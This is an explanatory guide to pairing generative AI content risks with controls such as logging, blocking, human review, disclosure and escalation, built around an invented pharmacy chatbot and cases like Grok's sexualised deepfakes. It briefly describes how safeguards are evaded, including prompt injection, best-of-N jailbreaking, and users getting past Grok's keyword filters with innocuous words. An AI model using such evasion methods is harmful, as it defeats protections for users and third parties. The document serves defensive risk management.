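# Pairing generative AI content risks with logging, blocking, human review, disclosure and escalation

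## What a risk register is and where controls act in a generative AI product

A risk register is a maintained list of what could go wrong with a product or an organisation. Each row describes one risk, what the organisation does about it, how much risk remains after that, and who is responsible for it. Organisations have long kept such lists for hazards like fraud and computer break-ins. A company that offers generative AI, software that composes new text, images or sound in reply to a request, also has to list the ways that content itself can hurt someone.

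The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, starts from the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The EU's definition fits content risks better because a harm is an injury, loss or wrong to somebody, and content risks usually harm a customer or a stranger. For example, a double dose hurts the patient whether or not it ever costs the company anything.

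The register template in the NIST guide has twelve columns. Several identify and rank the risk. Two hold estimates of its likelihood and impact, which combine into an exposure figure (in the simplest version, the loss multiplied by its probability). The rest cover the response, its cost, its status and the risk's owner. The owner can accept the risk, share its cost with another party such as an insurer, avoid it by dropping the activity, or mitigate it with controls. A control is a working mechanism or procedure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is what remains once the controls have acted.

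Take an invented product, an online pharmacy whose chat assistant answers one million requests a day. Customers ask it about doses, side effects and late parcels, and it can look up medicine leaflets and order records. The pharmacy's register lists five content risks, each with one main control:

- R1 is a wrong dose. A father asks how much fever syrup to give a two-year-old and gets the figure for a child of eight. The control is human review, a pharmacist's judgement on the answer.
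- R2 is instructions for misuse. Someone asks how to get high on a cough medicine, and the assistant explains. The control is blocking: software stops the request or the answer before it takes effect.
- R3 is a customer who takes the assistant for a pharmacist and so never asks a real one. The control is disclosure, a notice that the answers come from AI and have limits.
- R4 is a customer who writes that they intend to die by suicide. The control is escalation, which passes the case to someone with the authority and means to act.
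- R5 is slow theft of data. One account asks hundreds of harmless-looking questions over many chats and pieces together other customers' addresses and prescriptions. The control is logging, a record of requests, outputs and control decisions for later examination.

A pairing is the claim that a named control reduces a named risk by a stated amount. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of the day's million requests would get misuse instructions from the assistant, and that the filter stops 90 of them. The pairing of R2 with blocking is then a claim of a 90 percent reduction, and ten harmful answers a day remain. If those ten go to the most determined users, more than 10 percent of the original harm remains, and an owner who records "90 percent" has understated the residual risk.

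### Why a policy is not yet a control

If the pharmacy writes "staff must check outputs" beside R1, it has recorded a policy, which doesn't by itself complete the row. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes policies from control activities in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Policies are statements of what management expects, procedures are the actions that carry them out, and control activities are the actions that specifically reduce a risk. The international standard ISO 31000 has a looser definition of a control, reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Control* page. It covers any process, policy, device or practice that maintains or changes risk, with a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. Under this definition, a policy can count as a control if it changes the risk, but the register's owner has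 to show that it does.

On April 9, 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that contained case citations an AI tool had made up, despite the firm's strict policy on AI use. Nine days later, the partner Andrew Dietderich described the firm's safeguards in a letter of apology to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Lawyers got access to AI tools only after two training modules, and the firm tracked completion. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every answer and citation independently. The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the policy, and the firm's ordinary review of legal citations, which was separate from the AI rules, also missed the errors. Opposing counsel caught them. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes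 to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reported dozens of corrections across several documents, though Dietderich attributed some of the mistakes to manual error.

That account includes two different failures. The training requirement was a real control, but only over who could open the tools. The firm had a rule that AI output must be checked, but Dietderich mentioned no step that would have held back an unverified draft. The citation review was a full control, but it missed errors it was meant to catch. The pharmacy could fix the first kind of failure by having its software hold certain dosing answers until a pharmacist approves them, and record who approved them and when. It could detect the second kind only by measuring how well its reviews catch errors.

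The firm's case was one of many. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, cited a database of similar court incidents that had grown from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, though some of the growth may reflect closer monitoring. Many of the incidents involved small practices and people without a lawyer. Even a well-run control leaves some risk. GAO says controls provide "reasonable, not absolute, assurance", and lists human error, collusion and managers who override the rules among the reasons.

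### The path of one request

A customer of the pharmacy types, "My back is killing me, how many of these can I take?" Something can go wrong, or somebody can step in, at eight points between the question and its consequences.

1. The user's input. The chat window carries a notice that an AI system answers here and that a pharmacist is available by phone. This is disclosure, and it acts before the customer has read a word of the reply.
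2. The input filter. Software classifies the request. It can refuse a request for misuse instructions, which is blocking, or recognise a possible suicide threat and start an escalation. "Killing me" shows why the second job is hard.
3. The retrieved documents. The system fetches the leaflet for the medicine and the customer's order record and hands them to the model, a technique that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Access rights decide whose records it can fetch.
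4. The model. It receives the question, the documents and a system prompt, the standing instructions that the pharmacy wrote and the customer does not see, and it composes a draft.
5. The output filter. Software checks the draft and can block it. It can also hold the draft for a pharmacist, which puts human review ahead of delivery.
6. The user again, now as a reader. A line under the answer gives its limits, and the customer decides whether to act on it.
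7. The log. The system stores the request, the documents, the draft and what each filter decided. Logging therefore draws on every earlier step, even though it appears late in the list.
8. The reviewer. A pharmacist reads a selection of stored conversations, corrects what is wrong, and escalates what needs somebody else.

*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a working assistant for academic policy questions that applies controls before, during and after generation. One component recognises prohibited kinds of question and returns a standard refusal before any retrieval. Instructions in the prompt and a fixed output structure constrain the model while it writes. Another component then reads the draft, corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with major ones. The system logs all of these events. The developers warn that strict filters often turn away legitimate questions that contain a forbidden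 term. Their system therefore searches for related material it is allowed to discuss and offers the user a rephrased question to click on. A pharmacy's assistant would have the same problem with a word like "overdose", which frightened parents use as well as people who mean harm.

The output filter is the last point where software can stop an answer before the customer sees it. The design in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) relies on this filter, which may block a bad answer even when an attack has already passed the input filter and influenced the model. The design uses the same classifier, a language model, for both filters, which simplifies maintenance and keeps the interpretation of the rules consistent. But sharing a classifier probably also makes a phrasing that gets past the input filter more likely to get past the output filter.

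Once the assistant can take actions, those actions need checks as well as the text, because a conversation can read well even when the resulting action is wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing the behaviour of AI agents (models that act through software tools), divides these checks into those before, during and after an action. If the pharmacy let its assistant place repeat orders, software would have to confirm beforehand that the customer had asked for the order and that the quantity made sense, then check afterwards what the order had changed.

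### Preventing, detecting and responding

GAO distinguishes preventive from detective controls by timing. A preventive control acts before an unwanted event, while a detective control discovers the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. Quinn and colleagues divide controls more finely, including deterrent controls, which discourage attackers, and corrective controls, which offset damage after it happens.

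Blocking prevents people from reading harmful output, such as instructions for misusing cough medicine, when the filter stops it. Logging makes detection possible, but a person or program has to examine the log. It may also deter the owner of the account in R5, if they know that the pharmacy keeps records. Escalation responds to a case that a filter or reviewer has already noticed by handing it to somebody who can help.

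The effect of human review depends on where on the path it happens. A pharmacist who approves a dosing answer before delivery prevents the harm in R1, but the customer has to wait. If the pharmacist instead reads it the next morning, they can only detect the error, and the father may already have given the syrup. Both arrangements would appear in the register as "human review", so the row has to show which one the company uses.

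Disclosure fits the scheme least well. It leaves the answer unchanged and aims to influence what the customer does with it, so it works only if the customer reads and understands the notice. For example, a customer who knows that no pharmacist wrote the answer may call one.

GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most efficient use of resources, and to strengthen and speed up detection where prevention isn't feasible. Two of the pharmacy's risks show the limits of that ordering. In R5, no single request is harmful, so a filter that judges requests one at a time has nothing to block, and the pattern appears only in the record of many chats. In R4, the customer was already in danger before the chat began, and blocking the message would leave them with only a refusal.

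According to GAO, the value of a detective control also depends on how soon a correction follows. The correction can address the event itself or the flaw in the process that led to it. If a pharmacist finds a wrong dose after a week, it is too late to help that child, but the pharmacy may still correct the leaflet text that produced the error, which protects the next child.

### What makes generative AI harder to control

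None of these five controls is new, and banks and hospitals use versions of them all, but generative AI is a new thing to control. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, a briefing by Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom from a research centre at MIT, traces risk to the training data, the model, the user's prompt, the system prompt, the output and how people use that output, with retrieved data and agents as further sources. It draws on interviews with 62 data and technology executives from 41 organisations in the first half of 2025. Such interviews can show where executives have met trouble, but not how often it happens.

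The briefing separates embedded risks, which a company inherits with the technology, from enacted risks, which arise from its own choices. The pharmacy did not select the model's training data and cannot see why the model produced a given figure, so a tendency to invent doses is embedded. The pharmacy did write the system prompt and decide which records the assistant may search, so risks arising from those decisions are enacted. It also chose all five of its controls, even where they contain a fault that came from the vendor. Its main options for addressing the fault itself are to choose its vendor carefully, evaluate the model independently, and require the vendor by contract to announce changes.

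The most obvious difficulty is open-ended input. A conventional dosing calculator has a box for the child's weight and rejects anything that is not a plausible number. A chat window accepts slang, misspellings, a question about a neighbour's prescription, or a pasted document with hidden instructions that manipulate the model, an attack called prompt injection. Nobody can list every input in advance and write a rule for each. Van der Meulen and colleagues found that retrieval can also surface data that users technically had permission to see but previously had no way of finding, such as executive pay in a search for salary benchmarks. For the same reason, lax permissions on order records would make R5 far easier to bring about.

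A model can also give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gives the wrong dose once in every thousand times it is asked a certain question. A tester who asks the question a hundred times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no error (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If ten thousand customers ask it in a day, about ten will get the wrong dose. And vendors update their models, sometimes without adequate notice, so a control that worked last month may face different errors this month.

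The hardest problem for a filter is that the harm depends on who is reading. The amount of paracetamol that damages the liver is useful information for a nurse, or for the parent of a toddler who has found the packet. The same sentence is dangerous for a customer in the state that R4 describes, and the filter checks only the sentence. Readers also differ in their ability to spot mistakes, and polished output makes this harder. One executive in the MIT interviews described a rule that barred staff from using the tool if they could not answer yes to the question "Do you have the expertise to challenge the output?" An employer can enforce that rule on staff, but it would not work for the pharmacy's customers, who come to the assistant because they do not know the answer.

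## Writing risk entries and choosing a control for each

The first draft of a risk register often consists of categories. Suppose the pharmacy lists "misinformation" in the top row, rates it "medium" and enters "staff monitor outputs" as the control. Nobody can test that row. "Misinformation" could mean a wrong delivery date for a parcel or a wrong dose, and the row doesn't specify whom it could hurt or which of the day's million answers staff should check.

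### From a category to an entry

A risk entry needs a cause, an event, a harmed person and a point in the request path where someone or something can still step in. The pharmacy can rewrite its vague row as R1:

- Cause: the system retrieves the leaflet for a stronger version of the syrup, or the model takes the figure from the wrong age band.
- Event: the assistant gives a customer a dose above the leaflet's maximum for the patient.
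- Harmed person: the patient who takes that dose, such as the two-year-old whose father asked.
- Point in the path: the error arises in the retrieved documents or in the model, and the output filter is the last place where the pharmacy can hold the answer back.

The wording of the event matters most, because every later measurement is a count of events. It should be precise enough that two pharmacists with the leaflet in front of them would agree on whether a given answer contains the event. The choice of control also depends on who is harmed. In R1 this is often a child who never sees the chat, so a warning under the answer helps only if a parent reads it and acts on it.

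For each pairing, the company then needs to specify the control, how much it expects the control to reduce the risk, the threshold at which the control acts, a test that could disprove the expected reduction, and an owner responsible for the result.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 2026) reports that Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk in its first four annual risk reports for Facebook and Instagram, and that the risk remained largely unchanged throughout. In the Commission's preliminary view, which Meta can still contest, the company had not sufficiently assessed the specific tactics that scammers kept using, such as AI-generated public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. The example shows why a risk entry should include the cause. It is hard to choose a control for "scam advertisements",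 but "anonymous accounts post fake endorsements in bulk" points towards checking who the advertisers are, which is one of the remedies the Commission proposed.

### When to split an entry

The word "misinformation" covers at least two of the pharmacy's five risks, but they need separate rows because they call for different controls. R1 is a wrong answer, and a notice about AI does little to address it. In R3 the customer is mistaken about who wrote the answer, which may be entirely correct, so correcting answers doesn't help.

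*Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) similarly says that a risk is hard to manage as a single item if its parts need wholly different mitigation. Its example is "human-AI configuration", a category in NIST's draft list of risks that included both people who distrust automation too much and models that deceive people.

The pharmacy should split an entry only when its parts need a different control, owner or test. The wrong leaflet and the wrong age band are different causes, but the same pharmacist catches both errors at the same point and one test covers them, so a second row would only add paperwork. R4, however, does need splitting. A customer who writes that they intend to die is in danger whatever the assistant replies. If the assistant then describes a method, that is a second event with a different cause, and a filter can stop it.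 The pharmacy could add this second event to R2, whose filter already checks for dangerous instructions, if the owner of R2 knows about it and tests for it.

Some items on a draft register are not risks. Murray and colleagues distinguish risks from missing safeguards and from "risk drivers", which make other risks worse without causing harm directly. "We have no filter for Spanish" is a missing safeguard and belongs in the R2 row as a reason why the residual risk is higher than it looks. "The vendor may change the model without notice" is a driver. It could raise R1 and R2 at once, but a row of its own would have no harmed person and no event to count. They also recommend limiting overlap between risks if the list will be used to assign owners, because otherwise two managers may each assume the other is handling an incident.

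### What the published lists offer

A company does not have to begin with a blank page. The best-known American list is in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in the volume called the Generative AI Profile. It contains twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, which is false content that a model states with confidence
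3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenisation
7. human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and treating the system as a person
8. information integrity
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. value chain and component integration, which concerns parts from outside suppliers

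All five of the pharmacy's risks fit NIST's categories. The wrong dose is a confabulation. A reader might look for it under information integrity, which includes "misinformation", but NIST is mostly concerned there with false content that spreads through society. R3 belongs to human-AI configuration and R5 to data privacy. R2 and R4 both touch the third category, which includes advice to harm oneself or break the law, but they need different controls. NIST notes that people disclose mental health problems to chatbots and react badly to unhelpful replies when they are in distress, so a bare refusal could deal with R2 and make R4 worse.

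The profile also suggests actions for governing, mapping, measuring and managing these risks. They concentrate on governance, the provenance of content, testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. Murray and colleagues found gaps in how NIST's draft matched actions to risks. It linked regular reviews of provenance techniques, which record where content came from, to information integrity but not to intellectual property. It also linked adversarial exercises to "unknowns", which was not one of the twelve risks. Murray and colleagues also pointed out that one action often addresses several risks and one risk often needs several actions. A register with one control per row, like the pharmacy's, is therefore a simplification.

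*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 distinct mitigations from 13 frameworks dated 2023 to 2025. NIST's profile supplied 203 of these, more than any other document. Seven frameworks explicitly matched their mitigations to risks, two did so implicitly by mentioning a risk in a mitigation's description, and four did not do so at all. The seven explicit frameworks account for 539 of the mitigations, so roughly a third of the collection has no explicitly matched risk.

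The team sorted the mitigations into four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability) with 23 subcategories. Sixteen mitigations did not fit any of these. The team had also tried grouping mitigations by the risk each one addresses, but more of them fitted a structure based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a measure targets the technology or human behaviour. The categories are therefore useful for looking up a kind of control. For example, filters appear under content safety controls, and the monitoring that request logs support appears under post-deployment monitoring. The categories are less useful for someone who starts with a specific risk, such as a wrong dose, and needs a control for it.

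*Controls*, a table from Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), comes closer to a set of pairings. For each of 24 controls, it gives a short description, the parties who can implement it, and the risks it addresses. Checking and cleaning a model's output, for example, addresses prompt injection, rogue actions and two kinds of data exposure. Knowing who can implement each control saves the pharmacy time. It buys its model from a vendor, so it can set aside the controls that only a model's creator can carry out, such as cleaning the training data, and ask the vendor about them.

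But SAIF focuses on security and privacy, which limits the risks it matches to controls. Its control for informing users is matched to sensitive data disclosure and excessive data handling, but not to the risk that a customer mistakes software for a pharmacist. Seven of the 24 controls, including red teaming (deliberate attacks on one's own product) and incident response, have only "All" in the risk column. That may well be fair, since an incident team can respond to anything, but it doesn't help the owner of R1 choose a control.

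A company cannot learn from any of this how much a control would reduce its risk. The SAIF table has no column for effect size or for a test. Such columns are rare because the effect depends on the product and its users as much as on the control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter catches 95 percent of plain requests for misuse instructions and 60 percent of disguised ones. It would catch 91.5 percent of all such requests in a product where a tenth are disguised, but only 77.5 percent in one where half are. A single figure in a public table would be wrong for at least one of these products.

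Measurement is also difficult, and NIST calls the science of AI measurement and safety generally immature. Saeri and colleagues found that "red teaming" and "risk management" meant different actions by different people in different frameworks. Red teaming also reduces a risk only if somebody fixes the weaknesses it finds, so nobody could put a number on its effect in a table without knowing what happens next. Testers need an event to count, but most published tables match controls to categories instead.

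The lists are most useful for finding omissions. The pharmacy can go through NIST's twelve risks and check whether each one covers something that could happen in its own product. It then has to decide for itself which control to pair with each risk.

### Five questions for choosing a control

The pharmacy can choose the main control for an entry by asking five questions in order.

1. Does the harm follow as soon as somebody sees the content, or so soon afterwards that no correction could arrive in time? If so, the control has to act before delivery, and the second question decides which one. If not, go to the third.
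2. Can software recognise the harmful content from the text alone? If it can, use blocking. If the judgement needs facts or expertise that a filter lacks, use human review before delivery.
3. Does the harm show only across many requests? If so, use logging, with a person or program that examines the log.
4. Can users protect themselves if the company tells them something? If so, use disclosure.
5. Must someone outside the product act? If so, use escalation.

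R1 leaves the path at the second question. The father may measure out the syrup within a minute of reading the answer, so the control has to be applied before the answer reaches him. Software can pick out drafts that contain a dose, but a pharmacist has to review them because whether "10 ml" is right depends on the child's weight and the strength of the syrup.

R2 also leaves there, with the opposite result. Nobody can take back instructions once a customer has read them, and a filter can usually recognize them from the text. Specifying what the filter should look for still takes some work. In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, an IBM Research report, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between listing a risk and having a rule that software can enforce. In their experience, policy discussions easily end in wording too abstract to act on. They propose a structured file with fields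 for the risk, the type of reply, what a reply may contain, what it cannot contain, and a named exception that the system raises when a request or reply breaks the rule. For R2, the "cannot contain" field might list amounts and combinations that produce a high. The "may contain" field might list the dangers of an overdose and a poison helpline number, so that a frightened parent still gets an answer. The file only defines what the filter should do, so the pharmacy would still have to measure how often the filter does it.

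In R3, reading the answer causes no harm, and no pattern builds up over many requests. A customer who knows they are talking to software can still call a pharmacist, so the fourth question leads to disclosure.

R4 reaches the fifth question. One message is enough to reveal the danger, but a notice about the limits of AI would not protect someone who intends to die, so another person has to act. R5 stops at the third question because the risk is visible only across many chats.

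A company can use the questions to choose a main control, then continue down the list to find a second. For example, if an account keeps rephrasing a blocked R2 request, logging would also help because the pattern spans many requests. The questions are a way to order the decision, and no study has tested whether companies that use them choose better controls. But to answer them, the owner has to state when the harm happens and who could prevent it, which is information missing from a severity rating of "medium".

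The resulting register looks like this. All its figures are invented, and the claims are first estimates for the tests to correct.

| Entry | Control | Owner | Threshold | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: wrong dose | Human review before delivery | Chief pharmacist | Every draft that states a dose for a child waits for approval | Stops 80% of wrong doses among the drafts it holds | Mix known wrong doses into the queue and count how many the pharmacists stop |
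| R2: misuse instructions | Blocking at the output filter | Head of safety engineering | The filter's risk score passes a set cut-off | Stops 90% of harmful answers | Send plain and disguised requests for misuse instructions and count the answers that get through |
| R3: assistant taken for a pharmacist | Disclosure in the chat window and under answers | Product manager | Every chat, and again under any answer about a medicine | Halves the number of customers who hold the false belief | Show the chat with and without the notice and ask people who answered them |
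| R4: stated intent to die by suicide | Escalation to trained staff | Head of patient safety | Any statement of intent, including doubtful ones | 81% of these customers reach a trained person within five minutes | Send staged messages at all hours and time the handover |
| R5: slow theft of customer data | Logging with an automatic alert | Head of security | One account asks about more than five other people in 30 days | Flags 75% of such accounts before they complete one customer's record | Let scripted accounts collect marked, fictitious records and see when the alert comes |

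The threshold column shows that R1 holds only answers about children, a decision that the phrase "human review" would have hidden. Wrong doses for adults go straight to the customer, so the chief pharmacist has to count them as residual risk or write a second entry with a control that the pharmacy can afford.

The claims also differ in how directly they measure harm. R1 and R2 count harmful answers. R3 measures what customers believe, and some who know they are talking to software will still not call anyone. R4 counts handovers because the pharmacy could not tell how many deaths it had prevented from its own records. These measures are reasonable, as long as nobody later reads "81 percent" as the share of lives saved.

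### Grok and a control that did not fit the risk

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The most detailed public account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law. People could reach Grok through a chat function inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a thread. Only tagging made Grok post the resulting picture in the thread, where anyone who could see the thread could see it.

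On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The companies became aware of the sexualised images on December 28. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million of these images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the exact number.

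NIST had already included sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults in its eleventh risk category in July 2024, and xAI's own privacy assessment mentioned photorealistic images used for sexual exploitation and blackmail. But xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. One safeguard limited how many requests people could send without logging in, on the reasoning that xAI could identify and ban bad actors who had accounts. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI did not consider that large numbers of users might generate such deepfakes where safeguards were insufficient. It also did not assess the @Grok account separately, because it saw the account as another way to reach existing functions. If this assessment is read as a risk entry, xAI named the event but underestimated the cause and left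 out the point where private output became public.

The existing filters did not fit the risk well either. They included classifiers that checked for particular words, such as "child", and lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Users got around the safeguards with harmless-looking words. Fingerprint lists are designed to recognise known images, so they probably offered little protection against new ones.

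The restriction that drew the most attention came on January 8, when xAI and X stopped users without a paid subscription from generating images through @Grok. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that critics called the change "insulting" and "not effective". The technology site TechSpot presumed that the restriction relied on subscribers behaving themselves, since X had their names and card details. It also noted that anyone could still generate images in the separate app, which did not post them publicly.

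The five questions show why a paywall is a poor match for this risk. The person harmed is the one in the photograph, who may not use Grok at all, and the harm begins when others see the picture, so the control has to stop the picture before it appears. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make requests and may deter some of the rest, but it does not distinguish a request to undress a stranger from a harmless request. Like the earlier login rule, it relies on knowing who the user is.

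The companies introduced blocking by content in two stages. They told the commissioner that on January 8, the day of the paywall, they also stopped @Grok from answering prompts that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. On January 14, they extended the block to the chat function inside X and to the separate app, for paying users as well. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported X's announcement of new restrictions that day. For almost a week, whether a request was blocked could depend on where the user typed it.

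X later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. This claim pairs a risk with a control but lacks a baseline. The commissioner's office objected that it was unclear what total X had halved, and xAI supplied no figures for the separate app. Halving a few hundred images leaves a very different risk from halving three million. Samples by the organisation AI Forensics do have a denominator. Of more than 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1, over half showed people in minimal clothing, and by January 13 and 14 the share was close to 10 percent. Most of that drop came before the wider block. But the samples measured clothing, not consent, and a share cannot show how many images remained.

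In its updated privacy assessment, X cited the incident itself as proof that its response protocol worked. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce their technical measures.

In June 2026 the commissioner found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law and had not shown that their new safeguards worked. The commissioner, who cannot issue orders under the current law, recommended that they suspend the image tool until they had shown this. The companies disputed the findings and did not suspend it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), they did agree to supply quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that the safeguards work.

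European regulators have concentrated on the risk assessment. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation on January 12, asking among other things whether X had updated its assessment before making a significant change to the service. Ofcom called the later block "a welcome development" but kept the case open. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate app, because British law generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on October 14, does not yet include a decision on whether X broke the law.

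The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a similar inquiry on January 26, which includes whether X submitted a risk assessment for Grok's functions before deploying them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports X has published under that law and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" on the grounds that X had it under control. She argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, since it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. Leaving a feature out of a risk register is a more basic failure than choosing a poor control, because without an entry there is no listed risk to match with a control.

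### When two controls add up

xAI had several layers of safeguards by the time of the Canadian findings. Most companies would want more than one control on a serious risk, and a second control adds more if it catches what the first one misses.

Take a blocker that misses 5 percent of harmful answers and a reviewer who misses 20 percent. These rates are invented, and the blocker is a better one than the filter in R2. The share that gets past both is the blocker's miss rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on the answers that the blocker let through. If the two make their errors independently, the reviewer misses 20 percent of those answers as well:

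0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

Now suppose that half of the answers that fool the blocker always fool the reviewer too, while the reviewer misses the usual 20 percent of the other half. The reviewer's miss rate on this group is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.60, and the result is three times as bad:

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

Of 1,000 harmful answers, 30 reach customers instead of 10. At worst, the reviewer misses everything the blocker misses, so 50 get through and adding the reviewer has no benefit, even though the reviewer seems reasonably effective when measured alone.

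Different controls often fail on the same cases because the same features make a case difficult for both filters and reviewers. Misuse instructions written as a short story may pass the filter because no sentence looks like an instruction, and then pass a tired reviewer for the same reason. A reviewer who knows the filter has approved an answer may also check it less carefully, a tendency called automation bias. NIST warns of correlated failures when many organisations depend on one algorithm, and the same reasoning applies to two filters that share a classifier.

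Testing each control separately would hardly reveal the problem. In the example with shared errors, a reviewer who saw all 1,000 harmful answers would catch 78 percent of them instead of 80 percent, but the same reviewer catches only 40 percent of those that get past the blocker. The pharmacy therefore has to run its test cases through the controls in their real order and count how many of the blocker's misses the reviewer catches.

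Multiplying miss rates also assumes that the reviewer sees every answer the blocker passes, and in time. If the pharmacists read one answer in a hundred, they will see, on average, half of one of the 50 harmful answers that get past the blocker. Adding such a review to R2 barely changes the residual risk, though the pharmacy may still learn what its filter misses. A log that somebody reads the next day has the same limitation. A notice that answers come from AI would not change R2 at all, because a customer who wants to misuse a cough medicine isn't relying on a pharmacist's judgement.

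Other controls depend on each other, so their success rates multiply. In R4, the filter first has to detect the message, and then a trained person has to respond. If each step works nine times in ten and the steps fail independently, the control works in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases, the 81 percent given in the register. A third, equally reliable step, such as finding the customer's location for an ambulance, would lower this to about 73 percent. The owner of R4 would therefore gain more from removing a step, or from making the weakest one more reliable, than from adding another stage of approval.

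## Logging: what to record, how long to keep it and who may read it

The thief in R5 asks ordinary questions from one account. On Monday they ask whether a parcel for Anna Lindqvist has left the warehouse, and on Thursday whether her usual tablets are back in stock. Many customers ask such things for a parent or neighbour, so only a record of many requests reveals the theft.

One reason AI developers keep records is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and data extortion campaigns also show up only when classifiers can compare many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) warns that some serious risks may be visible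 only across several interactions.

Logging helps less with the pharmacy's other four risks. It can show how often the assistant gives a wrong dose or what it told a customer in danger, but only after the customer has received the answer.

A log that nobody reads does little to reduce risk. For R5, the system has to record each lookup, a program has to search the records and send an alert, and a person with the authority to suspend the account has to open it. If the alert arrives on Friday evening and the security team opens it on Monday, the thief can continue the lookups all weekend.

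### What a record contains

Someone who was not there should be able to work out from the log what the customer saw and why. This invented record shows one step of the theft in R5:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | November 14, 2026, 09:32:07 UTC |
| Account (pseudonym) | c-7719 |
| Prompt | "Is Anna Lindqvist's parcel still going to 12 Mill Lane?" |
| Retrieved sources | Order 55120, which belongs to customer c-2093 |
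| Model version | Vendor's October release |
| System prompt version | 41 |
| Output | "Yes, it should arrive at 12 Mill Lane on Tuesday." |
| Input filter | Score 0.04, cut-off 0.80, passed |
| Output filter | Score 0.11, cut-off 0.80, passed |
| Reviewer action | None |

An assistant can reveal one customer's address to another even when both filters work as designed. If the log includes the retrieved sources, the security team can see that the order belongs to a different customer from the one asking. If it includes only prompts and outputs, the team would have to search for names in free text.

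If a pharmacist finds three wrong doses in a week, the version fields can show whether the errors began with the vendor's update or with the pharmacy's own edit to the system prompt. Storing each filter's score as well as its decision lets the pharmacy calculate how many past requests a stricter cut-off would have stopped. The reviewer field should hold a name, a time and a decision. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has to record that too, or nobody can later tell an approved answer from an unread one.

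An assistant that takes actions needs a more detailed record. Google recommends logging an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning as a control for data disclosure and rogue actions, but does not list the fields to record. If the pharmacy's assistant could place repeat orders, the record would need to include each order and the customer's confirmation.

### The query for R5

The register sets the alert at more than five other people in 30 days. Suppose the system writes one row to a table called "lookups" each time the assistant opens a customer's record. In SQL, a common language for searching databases, the query is short:

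```sql
SELECT account, COUNT(DISTINCT record_owner) AS other_people
FROM lookups
WHERE record_owner <> account
  AND time >= CURRENT_TIMESTAMP - INTERVAL '30' DAY
GROUP BY account
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT record_owner) > 5;
```

It leaves out lookups of the customer's own record, counts how many different people each account has asked about, and lists the accounts that have asked about more than five people. This doesn't require the text of any chats.

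The query will also flag innocent people, such as a carer who orders for thirty residents of a nursing home. The pharmacy could register carers in advance and compare their lookups with a list of the people they look after.

The misses are more worrying. A man who wants his former partner's new address asks about one person, so he never reaches the threshold. To catch him, the pharmacy needs a second query that counts the different details each account has obtained about the same person. A thief who asks about only five people a month can still collect details on up to 60 in a year. One who spreads the work over twenty accounts would escape this query too. Grouping the rows by the record's owner, however, would show that many unrelated accounts had asked about the same customer. The register's 75 percent claim therefore depends on which of these thieves the test imitates.

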